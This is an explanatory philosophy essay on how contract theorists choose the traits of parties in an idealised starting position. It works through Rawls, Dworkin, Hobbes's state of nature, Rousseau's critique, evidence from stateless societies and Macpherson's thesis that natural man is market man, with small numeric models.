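# Idealised starting positions in contract theory and the problem of deciding what is essential to human beings

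## What a starting position is for, and the two ways of getting it wrong

In moral and political philosophy, social contract theories justify governments, laws or moral principles by appeal to an agreement among the people who live under them. Hardly anyone has ever made such an agreement, and most modern versions appeal instead to what people would agree to in an imagined situation. This situation is called the starting position, and the imagined people in it are called the parties. The parties have only the traits that the theorist gives them.

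The theorist has to decide which traits to give the parties in the starting position. With too few, they have no reason to agree on anything in particular, but with too many, the habits of the theorist's own society can pass for human nature.

A contract theorist describes the parties and their situation, works out what they would choose, and applies the result to actual people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* presents a general model of this argument, in which choosers N choose rules R in a setting M, and this gives real people N* a reason to endorse and comply with R, insofar as N* can share the reasons N had for choosing R. The last condition matters most, because if N chose R for reasons that mean nothing to N*, the choice gives N* no reason to endorse or comply with R.

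Philosophers have used starting positions for different purposes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. Thomas Hobbes and John Locke, in seventeenth-century England, both began from a state of nature, a starting position without government. Hobbes used it to argue that rational people would authorise one person to hold absolute power. Locke used it against absolute monarchy, arguing that a constitution is legitimate only if people with equal rights could have contracted into it without violating anyone's natural rights or duties. A century later, Jean-Jacques Rousseau treated the contract as a standpoint from which lawmakers and citizens could work out the common good and judge existing laws.

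The American philosopher John Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, used the starting position to settle more than earlier contract theorists had. His parties choose principles of justice for all the main institutions of a society, including property and the distribution of income. They choose as equals in what he calls the original position, behind a veil of ignorance that hides from each party his place in society, his talents, his values and which society he belongs to. Rawls argues that they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone and allow economic inequalities only where these benefit everyone, particularly the worst off.

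### A contract that nobody made

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin accepted Rawls's whole derivation for the sake of argument and asked why it should matter. An actual contract is in itself a reason to hold people to its terms, so someone who has miscalculated and signed a bad bargain is still bound by it. A hypothetical contract has no such force because, as Dworkin put it, "it is no contract at all".

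In his example, the owner of a painting does not know on Monday what it is worth and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday she learns that it is valuable. No court could fairly make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that she would have agreed on Monday.

Dworkin's poker example is subtler. Halfway through a hand, two players find that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other, who is about to win, refuses. The first player might naturally reply, "You would have agreed to this if we had discussed it beforehand." Dworkin thinks this reply has force only because throwing the hand in is plainly fair. If the winning player would have agreed beforehand only because he badly wanted a game and the other insisted, that hypothetical agreement gives him no reason to give up the pot now.

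The veil of ignorance makes the difficulty worse. Before a race, it may be in a gambler's interest to sell his ticket on a longshot for twice what he paid. That does not entitle anyone to take the ticket from him at that price when the horse is about to win. The parties behind the veil are like the gambler before the race, while real people, who know their talents, are like the gambler near its end.

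Hypothetical consent does seem to count in some cases. A doctor with an unconscious, bleeding patient may properly ask whether the patient would agree to a transfusion. Dworkin accepts this, but only because the patient was already inclined to agree when the doctor acted. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, builds a more general defence on such cases by separating two worries. The first is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. The second is that hypothetical consent is redundant. If a rational person would consent to government because life without it would be terrible, then that reason already justifies government without the consent.

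Enoch answers the second worry by comparing two unconscious patients who would benefit equally from a transfusion, one of whom is a Christian Scientist and would refuse it if conscious. Surely that makes some difference to what the doctor may do. But the defence transfers badly to politics, because contract theories mostly rely on conditions like "had he been rational", and Enoch suspects that these are less safe than "had she been conscious". Asking what a rational citizen would agree to is already, more or less, asking what reasons he has, though Enoch allows that a purely instrumental idea of rationality might escape this problem.

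Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, concedes that hypothetical consent cannot create political obligations or entitle a state to enforce anything. If someone weeds her garden unasked and then demands $25 because she would have agreed to pay it, she owes him nothing. But she argues that hypothetical consent can still show that a principle is justified, which is a separate matter.

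### The reply, and the burden it shifts

Rawls anticipated the question of why we should care about an agreement that nobody made. He answers that we already accept the conditions under which his parties choose, or that philosophical reflection could persuade us to accept them. On this view, the original position creates no new duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a device for discovering what people are already committed to by convictions they hold. Most people accept, for instance, that nobody should tailor principles to his own case. A man who knew he was rich might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would probably propose the opposite. Taking away their knowledge of their wealth is a vivid way of applying a rule that both would endorse in the abstract.

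Dworkin calls the original position a halfway point in a deeper theory, and he shows how a theorist can write that theory into the description of the parties. A theorist who believes that people have a natural right to life can imagine parties who rank security above every other aim, and Dworkin suggests that Hobbes's parties fit this pattern. Rawls's parties know none of their particular aims, which Dworkin reads as the expression of a right to equal concern and respect. In both cases the theorist builds a moral view into what the parties want or know, and the parties then choose that view.

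This is a good answer to the charge that hypothetical contracts do not bind, but it makes the justification depend entirely on the description. In *Contract Theory and Justification*, Sandel (2012) asks why, even if the parties would choose Rawls's principles, that gives us reason to believe in them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the description "does all the work" when all the parties reason alike, because a theorist who has fully specified one party's reasoning has already fixed the contract.

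Locke's state of nature shows how much can depend on what a theorist lets the parties know about themselves. His parties start with equal political rights, but they know their own sex, wealth and religion. On Rawls's reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, most of them could rationally give up their political rights to gain the benefits of government, and the result is a constitution under which only men with enough property can vote. If the parties didn't know those facts, the propertied men would lose their bargaining advantage, even though nobody would be reasoning any better.

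### The dilemma

An essential feature is a trait or circumstance that the theorist treats as belonging to human beings as such, and so builds into the starting position. A contingent feature belongs only to some societies, periods or groups. Over-inclusion is the mistake of treating a contingent feature as essential. Under-inclusion is the mistake of building in so little that the parties have no reason to choose one principle over another.

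1. Premise: an agreement in a starting position gives actual people a reason to accept a principle only if they have, or would accept on reflection, every feature on which the parties' choice depends.
2. Premise: the parties choose one principle over its rivals only if the description contains features that favour it.
3. Premise: the features that all human beings have, or would accept on reflection, do not favour any one principle over its rivals.
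4. So a description limited to those features yields no principle (from 2 and 3). This is under-inclusion.
5. So if a description does yield a principle, the choice depends on at least one contingent feature, which some people neither have nor would accept (from 2 and 3). To present that feature as part of human nature is over-inclusion.
6. So no starting position both yields a principle and gives every human being a reason to accept it (from 1 and 5).

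The steps follow, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 3 is the crux, and Rawls denies it. He hopes that several conditions, each weak enough to look trivial by itself, will together rule out a good deal. Where they turn out too weak, he looks for further premises that are equally reasonable. He would be content with a ranking of the main traditional theories of justice rather than a single winner. Gerald Gaus is less hopeful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that parties who resemble real people at all closely will agree that several contracts are better than none but disagree about which is best. If Gaus is right, premise 3 holds in a qualified form, since shared features can narrow the range of principles without selecting one.

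A theorist can also accept the conclusion and address a narrower audience than "every human being". Dworkin distinguishes two readings of the claim that Rawls's conditions express our moral capacity. The conditions may be innate in all human beings, or they may be so little questioned within a particular community that it could not drop them without changing how it argues about politics. He works with the second, more modest reading. Contingent features are not a problem on that reading, because everyone the theory addresses has them. But such a theory gives no reason to anyone outside the community who does not share them.

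### Dividing a harvest

Suppose two equally strong people farm a field, each growing half of a harvest of 100 sacks, and must agree on a rule for dividing it. The theorist says only that they are rational in the narrow sense Rawls takes from economics, meaning that they choose the most effective means to their ends. Since they have no ends yet, they have no basis for ranking equal shares above shares according to need, or either of these above giving everything to the older farmer.

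Even if the theorist adds the seemingly harmless assumption that each person wants as much grain as possible, that doesn't settle how they will divide it. Suppose each writes down a number of sacks. If the two numbers add up to no more than 100, both get what they wrote; otherwise both get nothing. Fifty each is stable, because neither can gain by changing only his own number. The same is true of seventy and thirty, or ninety-nine and one, and in whole sacks there are 101 such divisions. Bargaining theory has several formulas for choosing among outcomes like these, but they can disagree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many critics think bargaining gives a definite answer only under unrealistic or controversial assumptions.

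The theorist then adds that the parties value property above leisure. Each has 20 spare hours, an extra hour's work grows one more sack, and each values an hour of rest at three-quarters of a sack. They must choose between sharing the harvest equally and each keeping what he grows. Under equal shares, a farmer who works an extra hour gets only half a sack, which is less than the rest was worth to him, so neither works the spare hours and each ends up with 50 sacks. If each keeps what he grows, an extra hour earns him the whole sack, so both work all 20 hours and end up with 70 sacks each. The lost rest was worth 15 sacks to each, so each is better off by the equivalent of 5 sacks. They unanimously choose the second rule, and the theorist has derived a principle of private property.

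He derived it from one number, the value of an hour of rest in sacks. If that value is a sack and a quarter, nobody works the spare hours under either rule, so each person gets 50 sacks and the parties have no reason to prefer private property. The first description gave the parties too little basis for a choice, but the last gives them a taste that a theorist living among commercial farmers might easily mistake for human nature.

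In *A Dissertation On the Origin and Foundation of the Inequality of Mankind* (1755), Rousseau complained that earlier philosophers had carried into the state of nature ideas that people acquire only in society, so that "in speaking of the savage, they described the social man". Some of them gave every man a natural right to keep what belongs to him without explaining what "belongs" meant. Rousseau's own natural man wants food, a mate and sleep. His desires never go beyond his physical needs, so he would not give up an afternoon's sleep for goods he doesn't need.

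Rousseau's account of natural man shows that a theorist can describe a recognisable human being who lacks the taste for property. It does not prove that such people ever lived, and Rousseau explicitly sets the facts aside and calls his reasoning hypothetical. He too has to choose essential features. He gives natural man free will and a capacity for self-improvement, and holds that these separate human beings from animals.

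### Three questions about any feature

Someone who objects that a trait is "not really human nature" may mean one of several things, and a theorist who defends the trait as "realistic" may be answering a different objection. It helps to ask separately whether the trait is universal among human beings, whether it is morally relevant (whether it ought to affect which principles people live under), and whether the derivation depends on it, because the answers often differ.

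Nearly everyone is partial to their own case, yet Rawls designs the veil of ignorance so that this partiality cannot affect the choice, because he thinks it irrelevant to justice. Religious belief is less widespread, but it plainly bears on how a society should arrange its freedoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hypothetical parties so rational and well informed that they hold no religious beliefs. They would not bother to protect freedom of religion, and their agreement would be of little use to citizens who disagree about God.

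Theorists also include some traits mainly because the argument cannot proceed without them. Rawls's parties take no interest in one another's interests, though he does not think real people are like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he makes this assumption partly because benevolent parties would reach no definite choice, since it would be unclear whether they should care half as much about others as about themselves, or a fifth as much. David Hume similarly advised designing institutions as if every man were a knave, though he thought this false as a description of people. The maxim's defenders value it because rules that restrain knaves will still hold when a few turn up.

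A false assumption can be useful and still distort the result. If real people can rely on a fair amount of trust, parties who have none will settle for second-best arrangements that trusting people would find silly and inefficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records this objection. Even if the derivation depends on a trait, that is no evidence that people have the trait or that it ought to count.

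The farmers' taste for property does badly on this test. The derivation does depend on it, since changing one number removed the result, but nothing in the example suggests that it is universal. Even if everyone did prefer a sack of grain to an hour's rest, it would still be an open question whether a rule for sharing food should reward that preference when the same rule leaves nothing for a neighbour too ill to work.

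## How Hobbes gets from human nature to war

Hobbes developed his political theory around the time of the English civil wars. He wanted readers to put up with the inconveniences of an existing government rather than risk having none. He starts from claims about human beings that he expects anyone to accept and ends with a condition in which each person has good reason to attack the others.

In *De Cive*, Hobbes explains his method by comparing the state to a watch. To see what each wheel does, you have to take the watch apart. Nobody can do that to a state, but a philosopher can consider it as if it were dissolved and ask what people would then do. In a later chapter, he asks the reader to imagine men who have just sprung out of the earth "like mushrooms", fully grown and with no obligations to one another.

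The mushroom image removes parents, childhood, promises and loyalties, and leaves adults with their strength, reason and pride. Hobbes chose it as an idealisation, not a description of early humans, and he knew that nobody grows up this way. In his notes to the same book, he writes that infants cannot live without help, that a son is never in the state of nature because he is under the power of whoever protects him, and that education, not nature, makes people fit for society.

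### The steps of the derivation

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), gives the fullest version. He lays the groundwork in chapters 10 and 11, available in the Renascence Editions text, where he defines a man's power as his present means to obtain some future apparent good. Strength, eloquence, riches, friends and luck all count. So far he has assumed only that people want things and think ahead. But he also makes power comparative, since natural power is the "eminence" of a man's faculties, and he adds that a man's worth is his price, or what others would give for the use of his power. (The political theorist C. B. Macpherson later argued that Hobbes's natural people are really market people.)

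He then attributes to all mankind a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power". Hobbes explains this desire by insecurity rather than greed. A man who would be content with moderate power may still seek more, because he cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. His example is kings, who have the most power of anyone and still work to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad. In explaining the desire this way, Hobbes has already assumed that other people are a threat.

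Hobbes begins Chapter 13 with equality. He grants that some people are stronger than others, but claims that the weakest man can kill the strongest, either by stealth or by joining with others who are in the same danger. *De Cive* says more bluntly that killing is the greatest thing one man can do to another, so people who can kill each other are equals. He means that people are equally vulnerable, which is hard to deny, since everyone sleeps. His case for equality of mind is weaker. He says that prudence is only experience, which people gain equally in equal time if they apply themselves to the same things, and he jokes that the best sign of an equal distribution is that every man is contented with his share.

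Hobbes infers from men's equal ability that they have equal hope of getting what they want. If neither of two men is clearly stronger, neither has a reason to give way when both want the same thing. Hobbes then adds scarcity, because the two become enemies only if they cannot both have it. In *De Cive* he describes such goods as ones people can neither share nor divide. Two farmers with a hundred sacks of grain can divide them, so the harvest alone would not make them enemies.

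These premises give Hobbes three causes of quarrel: competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory. A man who plants and builds can expect others to band together and take his crop, and perhaps his life or liberty. The invaders then face the same danger from someone else. Hobbes thinks the most reasonable protection is anticipation, which means mastering as many people as possible, by force or trickery, until nobody left is strong enough to be dangerous. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would happily live within modest bounds, but they would not last long by defence alone, so they have to conquer too. The desire for glory makes men fight over a word, a smile or a different opinion, because each wants others to value him as highly as he values himself.

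The result is a war of every man against every man. Hobbes defines war as the known disposition to fight, just as foul weather is a tendency to rain over many days. In this condition nobody farms or builds, because nobody can count on keeping what they produce, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". There is no property, and nothing is unjust, because there is no law. Fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life incline people towards peace. They can work out by reason that each must give up his right to everything if the others do the same. But nobody will give up this right alone, and Hobbes thinks people keep promises only when they fear the consequences of breaking them, so they need a common power to enforce the agreement.

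Two of these steps are weaker than they look. By Hobbes's definition, kings with their forts, guns and spies are always at war with each other, yet he says that no general misery follows, because they protect their subjects' industry. So a standing readiness to fight stops people farming only if it leaves individuals too exposed to protect a field. Hobbes also needs to explain why people who can band together to attack a farm cannot do the same to guard it. He says that the weak can kill the strong by joining forces and that invaders arrive together, so people in this condition can evidently trust one another enough to go raiding. In *De Cive* he even says that they seek "fellows", by force or by consent, so that the war will not be against everyone.

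### Locked doors, civil war and America

Hobbes expected readers to distrust a conclusion inferred from the passions, so he appealed to their experience. A man arms himself for a journey, locks his doors at night and locks his chests inside his own house, although he knows that laws and officers exist to punish anyone who injures him. Hobbes asks what opinion this man has of his fellow citizens, his children and his servants.

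Locking one's door is good evidence of distrust but poor evidence of anticipation, because a man who locks his door stays behind it rather than going out to subdue his neighbours before they can rob him. One burglar among a thousand households is enough to justify a lock. Hobbes could reply that the man can safely stay indoors only because there are officers in the street, but this assumes that people would attack first without them, which the example was supposed to help establish.

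His evidence from civil war is better in one respect, because it concerns people who lived peacefully until they lost their common government. But armies and factions fight civil wars, and their members mostly obey commanders. Hobbes observes in *De Cive* that the fiercest wars are between sects of one religion or factions of one commonwealth. Those are quarrels about doctrine, which solitary people would not have.

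Hobbes admits that the war of all against all was "never generally so, over all the world", but he says that people in many places in America were living in it in his own day. He makes a large exception for the government of small families, because he thereby concedes that people can keep some peace without a sovereign. His picture of America is also unreliable. Widerquist and McCall (2017), in *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy*, quote Kinch Hoekstra, who traces Hobbes's list of what the natural condition lacks to a convention among European writers in the century after Columbus. They described peoples they considered uncivilised by listing, with much exaggeration, what those peoples lacked.

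### When a moderate person strikes first

Some readers objected that Hobbes was calling everyone wicked. In the preface to *De Cive*, Hobbes replies that even if the wicked are fewer than the righteous, we cannot tell them apart, so even the most honest people have to suspect others and strike first. Whether this follows depends on how much they would gain by striking first.

Suppose two strangers meet and each can wait or strike. The table gives the outcomes for a moderate person, who takes no pleasure in conquest.

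| His choice | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Strike | x | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the other strikes. On average, waiting gives him 3(1 − p) and striking gives him x(1 − p) + p. When x is less than 3, waiting is better if p is below (3 − x)/(4 − x). With x = 2 the threshold is 1/2, so he should wait unless the other is more likely than not to strike. With x = 2.8 the threshold falls to 1/6.

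Now suppose that one stranger in five is a glory-seeker who always strikes, and that the moderates cannot tell who these people are. If x = 2 and the other moderates wait, a moderate averages 2.4 by waiting and 1.8 by striking, so he waits too, and most meetings are peaceful. If x = 2.8, he still averages 2.4 by waiting but 2.44 by striking, so every moderate strikes and everyone ends up with 1. The only difference between the two cases is the gain from surprise.

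An even smaller minority can start a general war if the moderates differ among themselves. Suppose ten people out of 100 are glory-seekers. Among the moderates, ten have x = 2.9, which gives a threshold of 1/11, 35 have x = 2.8, and 45 have x = 2. The glory-seekers make the chance of attack about one in ten, which is enough for the x = 2.9 group to strike. That raises the chance to about one in five, so the x = 2.8 group strikes too. Now 55 people are striking, and the last 45 join them. If the 35 people with x = 2.8 had x = 2 instead, the violence would stop at twenty people.

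The zero in the table is also an assumption. It means that a person who waits does much worse when attacked than a person who fights back from the start. If a good wall raises that outcome from 0 to 1, then for any x below 3, striking first is never better than waiting, however many people attack. Hobbes's locked doors serve the same purpose as the wall. The philosopher Gregory Kavka, whose analysis Widerquist and McCall summarise, lists an advantage to the attacker among five assumptions that Hobbes needs. The others are natural equality, conflicting desires, foresight and limited altruism.

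The strangers in the example also meet only once. Neighbours who meet every week learn which of them attack people, so the peaceful ones no longer have to treat everyone as a possible enemy.

### Taking the premises away

If nobody cares about glory, war is certain only when x is above 3, so that robbing a peaceful neighbour is worth more than living in peace with him. When x is below 3, mutual waiting becomes stable, because nobody gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour. Mutual striking is stable too, since a person who waits while the other strikes gets 0 instead of 1. People who would all prefer peace can therefore remain at war if each expects the others to attack, but without glory Hobbes has lost his best reason for saying that they would expect it. The philosopher David Gauthier, whom Widerquist and McCall quote, reads Hobbes as deriving war from insecurity and not from innate hostility.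 That reading makes Hobbes's view of people less harsh, but he then needs either large gains from attack or a good deal of suspicion to explain war.

Ordinary differences in strength do not matter, because the weak can overcome the strong through stealth or alliances. But if one person could overpower all the rest together, the war would end. Hobbes says in Project Gutenberg's text of *De Cive* that the war is perpetual because equals cannot end it by victory, and that irresistible power confers a right to rule. The resulting government would rest on conquest rather than on an agreement among equals.

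If there were plenty of everything, people would stop fighting over food and land but not over honour. Hobbes says that glory, like honour, is something no man has if all men have it, so material abundance cannot make it less scarce. The theorist has to remove the desire for glory as well as material scarcity to leave people with nothing to fight about except mistaken fears. Rousseau does roughly this.

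### Rousseau's charge

In his 1755 *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality Among Men*, Rousseau complains that philosophers describe social man when they mean to describe natural man, and he names Hobbes as one of them. He says Hobbes included "a multitude of passions which are the work of society" in natural man's care for his own survival.

Glory is the clearest case, because a person who wants others to rank him highly must compare himself with them, which requires meeting the same people repeatedly. A solitary wanderer who may never see the same person twice has no reputation to defend. In Rousseau's story, comparison begins when neighbours gather in front of their huts to sing and dance, and the best singer or the handsomest dancer attracts the most attention. After that, people take every injury as an insult, and revenge becomes bloody.

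Rousseau attacks the other premises as well. If someone drives natural man away from one tree, he goes to the next. Nobody can easily make him a servant, because his master would have to tie him up every night. He hardly foresees in the morning what he will need in the evening, so he does not attack others to forestall distant dangers. He also feels pity, which Rousseau thinks even animals show. Pity would stop a strong man from robbing a child or a feeble old man if he could find food elsewhere. Hobbes had compared the wicked man to a sturdy child. Rousseau answers that this comparison combines strength with dependence, which never occur together in the state of nature, because a child is dependent and a strong adult is not.

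Rousseau agrees that war comes, but places it later than Hobbes does. Farming and metalworking lead to property and inequality, and then the rich seize what they can, the poor rob them, and fighting becomes constant. The rich then propose a government, mainly to protect what they own. Rousseau adds that most of the "savage nations" known to Europeans had already reached the stage of vanity and revenge, so their cruelty is not evidence about human beings in their natural state. This would rule out Hobbes's American example even if Hobbes had the facts right.

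Rousseau seems right that the desire for glory needs company, but it does not follow that the desire is contingent. Widerquist and McCall point out that no human population has ever lived without a society, and that people need others to survive through a normal life. If so, Rousseau's solitary wanderer is as unreal as Hobbes's mushroom man, since neither had anyone to bring him up. A passion that arises in every society is both social and universal. Rousseau also needs to claim that the strength of the desire for glory varies greatly with how people live. That is plausible, but he supports it mostly with conjecture.

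Hobbes can also reply that he was not describing early humans. According to Widerquist and McCall, he thought that even the most civilised people would turn violent without a state. On this reading, the parties in his state of nature are his own contemporaries without a government, so he can fairly give them the passions of social men. But his conclusion then applies only to people with those passions. If upbringing and custom helped to produce them, different customs might calm them, so Hobbes has not shown that only a sovereign can keep the peace.

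### What evidence about stateless societies can test

Widerquist, a philosopher, and McCall, an anthropologist, try to test Hobbes's conclusion against the record of people who lived without states. They distinguish the strong violence hypothesis, that stateless life is inherently and intolerably violent, from a weak version, that it is more violent than life under a state but not necessarily intolerable. They conclude that the strong hypothesis is false and that the verdict on the weak one is more complicated.

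Human beings have existed for about 200,000 years and states for only about 5,100, but most stateless life left few traces. Widerquist and McCall cite a review of modern human skeletons from Upper Palaeolithic Europe that found only five cases of major injury, two of them from sites that later turned out to be more recent, and eleven of minor injury. They take this to be a small fraction of a sample of perhaps thousands of skeletons. The earliest conclusive evidence of warfare comes from Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, where a grave about 13,000 years old held 59 skeletons, many with projectile points in the bones. Massacres became more common among early farmers. At Talheim in Germany, attackers killed 34 people of all ages, apparently most of a village, and wounds on the victims' backs suggest they were running away.

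On this account, violence rose as people settled down, stored food, lived more densely and became less equal, and it may have peaked in early states and empires. This fits Rousseau's order of events better than Hobbes's, though it does not support his picture of early humans as solitary wanderers. Nor does it imply that all foragers were peaceful. The anthropologist Mark Cohen, quoted by Widerquist and McCall, finds little skeletal evidence that hunter-gatherers were particularly violent and none that they were particularly nonviolent.

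The psychologist Steven Pinker is more favourable to Hobbes. Widerquist and McCall accept his evidence that states have become much better at keeping the peace over the last 500 years, and that most contemporary states have very little violence. They object only to projecting this trend back to the first states, because Pinker's own figures for violence in early states and stateless societies are similar.

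The skeletal evidence has serious limits. Many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone, and Widerquist and McCall concede that there are too few Palaeolithic skeletons to calculate a homicide rate. The stateless societies that anthropologists have observed directly are also unreliable evidence of life without states, since states had already affected nearly all of them, for example by taking territory. Excavation cannot settle how much violence is tolerable, either. Hobbes's definition of war as a known disposition to fight makes his account even harder to test, because such a disposition need not lead to any injuries. Fortifications are some evidence of fear, however, and his claim that there are no arts and no society without government is easy to check and false.

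Hobbes uses the state of nature to persuade actual people that they are better off under almost any government than under none, so his argument depends on what life without government would really be like. A defender can say that the state of nature is a logical construction and that Hobbes never claimed it was general. Widerquist and McCall (2024), in *Myths About the State of Nature and the Reality of Stateless Societies*, accept fanciful stories about prehistory if they are merely illustrative, but Hobbes's practical conclusion requires more than an illustration. If he means that war follows wherever there is no common power, a single stateless people with tolerable levels of violence refutes him, and Widerquist and McCall think that small nomadic bands provide several examples.

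If Hobbes means only that war follows when all his premises hold, the same bands do not refute him, because some of the premises may be false of them. People in a small band know one another, own little worth stealing and can often walk away from a quarrel. Widerquist and McCall report an explanation by the anthropologists Allen Johnson and Timothy Earle, who suggest that violence increases when people can no longer move away to avoid conflict, and that aggressive men then become useful to their neighbours. In that case Hobbes's derivation depends on crowding and stored wealth as well as on human nature. It may still be a fair warning to city dwellers who have never had to keep the peace without police, but it applies much less to foragers who could move to another valley.

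## Macpherson's charge that natural man is market man

In *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962), the Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson argued that Hobbes had mistaken the traits of people in a market society for human nature. Possessive individualism is his name for the idea that each person owns himself and his abilities and owes society nothing for them. He found this idea in English political thought from Hobbes to Locke, and he believed that the difficulties of modern liberal democracy came from it.

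Rousseau had already accused Hobbes of giving natural man the passions of social man. Macpherson tries to show exactly which step in Hobbes's argument fails unless the reader assumes a society, and then that this must be a market society.

### Removing the law and keeping the desires

Macpherson argues that Hobbes arrived at the state of nature by removing only the enforcement of laws and contracts. The people in it grew up under a government and still want what they learned to want there. Readers often suppose instead that Hobbes stripped people of everything they had acquired in society, because he did not intend the state of nature as history.

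*De Cive* shows the order of Hobbes's thinking clearly because it starts with how his contemporaries behave in company. He observes that they look to their own profit when they meet on business, and that when they meet for amusement they laugh at one another's defects and criticise anyone who is absent. He concludes that people seek company for advantage or glory. He then imagines them without any fear, and argues that they would try to dominate one another. When he restores their fear of each other, still without a government, they find their condition unbearable and look for a way out.

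*Leviathan* starts with the senses and the appetites and reaches society only later. Macpherson argues that Hobbes's reasoning began with society, and he explains the difference by a method Hobbes admired in Galileo, which breaks a thing into its simplest elements and then puts it together again. On this account, Hobbes first took apart the society around him but printed only the reassembly in *Leviathan*. Even in the book's state of nature, people quarrel over the goods of settled life, such as planted fields and houses.

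The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin admired Macpherson's book but rejected its main conclusions. In *Hobbes, Locke and Professor Macpherson* (1964), he points out that someone who has never heard of commerce or literature can still want a less poor and less dangerous life. He also argues that Macpherson's claim is a truism if natural man is just civilised man without civilisation, with a universal appetite for glory, power and riches. If Macpherson means that natural man's desires are peculiar to the rising middle class of seventeenth-century England, Berlin objects that he has to prove this and has not done so.

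Macpherson has shown that Hobbes's natural people are social people. Rousseau had said this already, but it was hardly a truism to readers who took Hobbes's natural man for a creature untouched by society. Berlin is right, though, that this part of the argument does not show that they are market people, since people in ancient Egypt also planted fields, built houses and cared about their reputations. Macpherson bases that further claim on chapters 10 and 11 of *Leviathan*.

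### From self-steering machines to a struggle for power

Macpherson reads the opening chapters as saying that a human being is like a self-steering machine. It takes in pressures through the senses, stores them in memory, calculates consequences, and moves towards whatever it expects to keep it going. Nothing in this description makes the machines conflict. Ten of them could live on separate islands, or share an orchard with more fruit than they could eat, without hindering one another.

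Yet by chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes attributes to all mankind a restless desire for power after power, which Macpherson takes to mean power over other people. Macpherson locates the change in chapter 10, where Hobbes first defines power neutrally, as the means to some future good, and then comparatively, so that strength counts only so far as it exceeds the strength of others. Hobbes had given the reason in *The Elements of Law*, circulated in 1640, where he argued that one man's power resists and hinders another's, so power is simply the excess of the one over the other. Macpherson says this is a new assumption, which Hobbes could not have deduced from his description of man as a machine.

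Berlin replies that the neutral definition of power remains the basic one, since Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, could have a restless desire for power and direct it at mastering his surroundings. This is a fair point about the word "power", but it does not help Hobbes. Crusoe's desire would bring him into conflict with nobody, so Hobbes still has to explain why one person's pursuit of power obstructs another's.

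Macpherson also has to explain why everyone joins the struggle. He argues from the text that Hobbes did not think everyone was born wanting unlimited power, so contented people must join in only to protect what they have. In the state of nature, violence threatens them. But chapters 10 and 11 describe people living under laws that forbid one subject to seize another's farm. Macpherson infers that ambitious people must have some lawful way of taking from contented people, and that it must operate continually and at every level of society.

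### Three models of society

Macpherson then asks what kind of society would provide such a way, and he compares three models.

The first is a status society, which includes ancient empires, feudal kingdoms and tribes. Custom or authority assigns each rank its work and reward. Nobody owns land unconditionally, and workers are tied to the land, to a fixed function or to a master. Great lords may fight over who becomes king, but ploughmen have little to fear from each other's ambition.

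In a simple market society, people choose their own work and exchange what they make, and the state enforces their contracts. Everyone has enough land or other resources to live by their own labour, so nobody works for wages. An ambitious weaver can make more cloth than his neighbour but cannot hire him. Macpherson offers this model mainly for analytical convenience and does not claim that it describes any historical society.

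The third model is the possessive market society. In the short form that the philosopher John Protevi gives in his *Notes on CB Macpherson, The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism*, it rests on eight postulates, which amount to the following:

1. No authority allocates work.
2. No authority fixes the reward for work.
3. An authority enforces contracts.
4. Everyone rationally tries to get as much as he can of what he wants.
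5. Individuals own land and may sell it.
6. Individuals own their capacity to labour and may sell it.
7. Some people want more than they have.
8. Some people have more skill, energy or possessions than others.

Those who have land and want more can hire those who have none. The labourer hands over the use of his powers for a wage, and the employer adds them to his own. In time, the society divides into owners and workers. According to *Possessive Individualism at 50* (Lindsay, 2012), Macpherson's single criterion for such a society, if he had to choose one, would be that labour is a commodity. He concluded that only this one of the three models meets Hobbes's requirements.

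A farm tenancy shows how ambition could put lawful pressure on someone who has none. A tenant grows 100 sacks of grain a year, pays 20 in rent and is content with the 80 he keeps. If custom fixes both the rent and the tenancy, his neighbours' ambitions cannot reduce his income. But if the landlord can rent the field to the highest bidder and landless people can sell their labour, a newcomer could hire two labourers for 50 sacks, raise the harvest to 180, offer 45 in rent and still keep 85. If the tenant matches that rent, he keeps only 55 sacks by farming as before, but 85 if he also hires two labourers. He never wanted more than his 80 sacks, but he has to expand to keep them, as Hobbes says moderate men must.

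The same example raises a doubt about whether the labour market is necessary. Suppose nobody may hire anyone, but the field still goes to the highest bidder. A newcomer willing to work longer hours could grow 120 sacks, offer 35 in rent and keep 85. If the current tenant matches that rent but works his usual hours, he keeps only 65, so he has to work longer to keep what he had. Competition for scarce land is enough to force this on him, even without a labour market.

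Macpherson's simple market society excludes this case only because he gives everyone in it the means to live by his own labour. He has left out a society in which land is scarce and open to bidders but labour is not for sale. He could answer that it would not last, since people who lose their land soon have nothing to sell except their labour. But they might instead become debtors or a lord's dependants, and which of these happens is a question of economic history that the models cannot settle. The economic historian William Letwin also criticised Macpherson's models, and Macpherson answered him in print in 1974.

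### Whether the struggle needs a market

Berlin thinks one person's power can be opposed to another's without a market. It is enough for two people to be close together and want scarce things, "say, roots, or caves to sleep in". He says that this makes the assumption social only in a trivial sense, if at all.

Berlin's example of two people who both want the same cave refutes the claim that opposition as such needs a market. But their quarrel may end when one of them gets the cave or they find a second. The example therefore does not supply the struggle Hobbes needs, which never ends and draws in people who already have caves.

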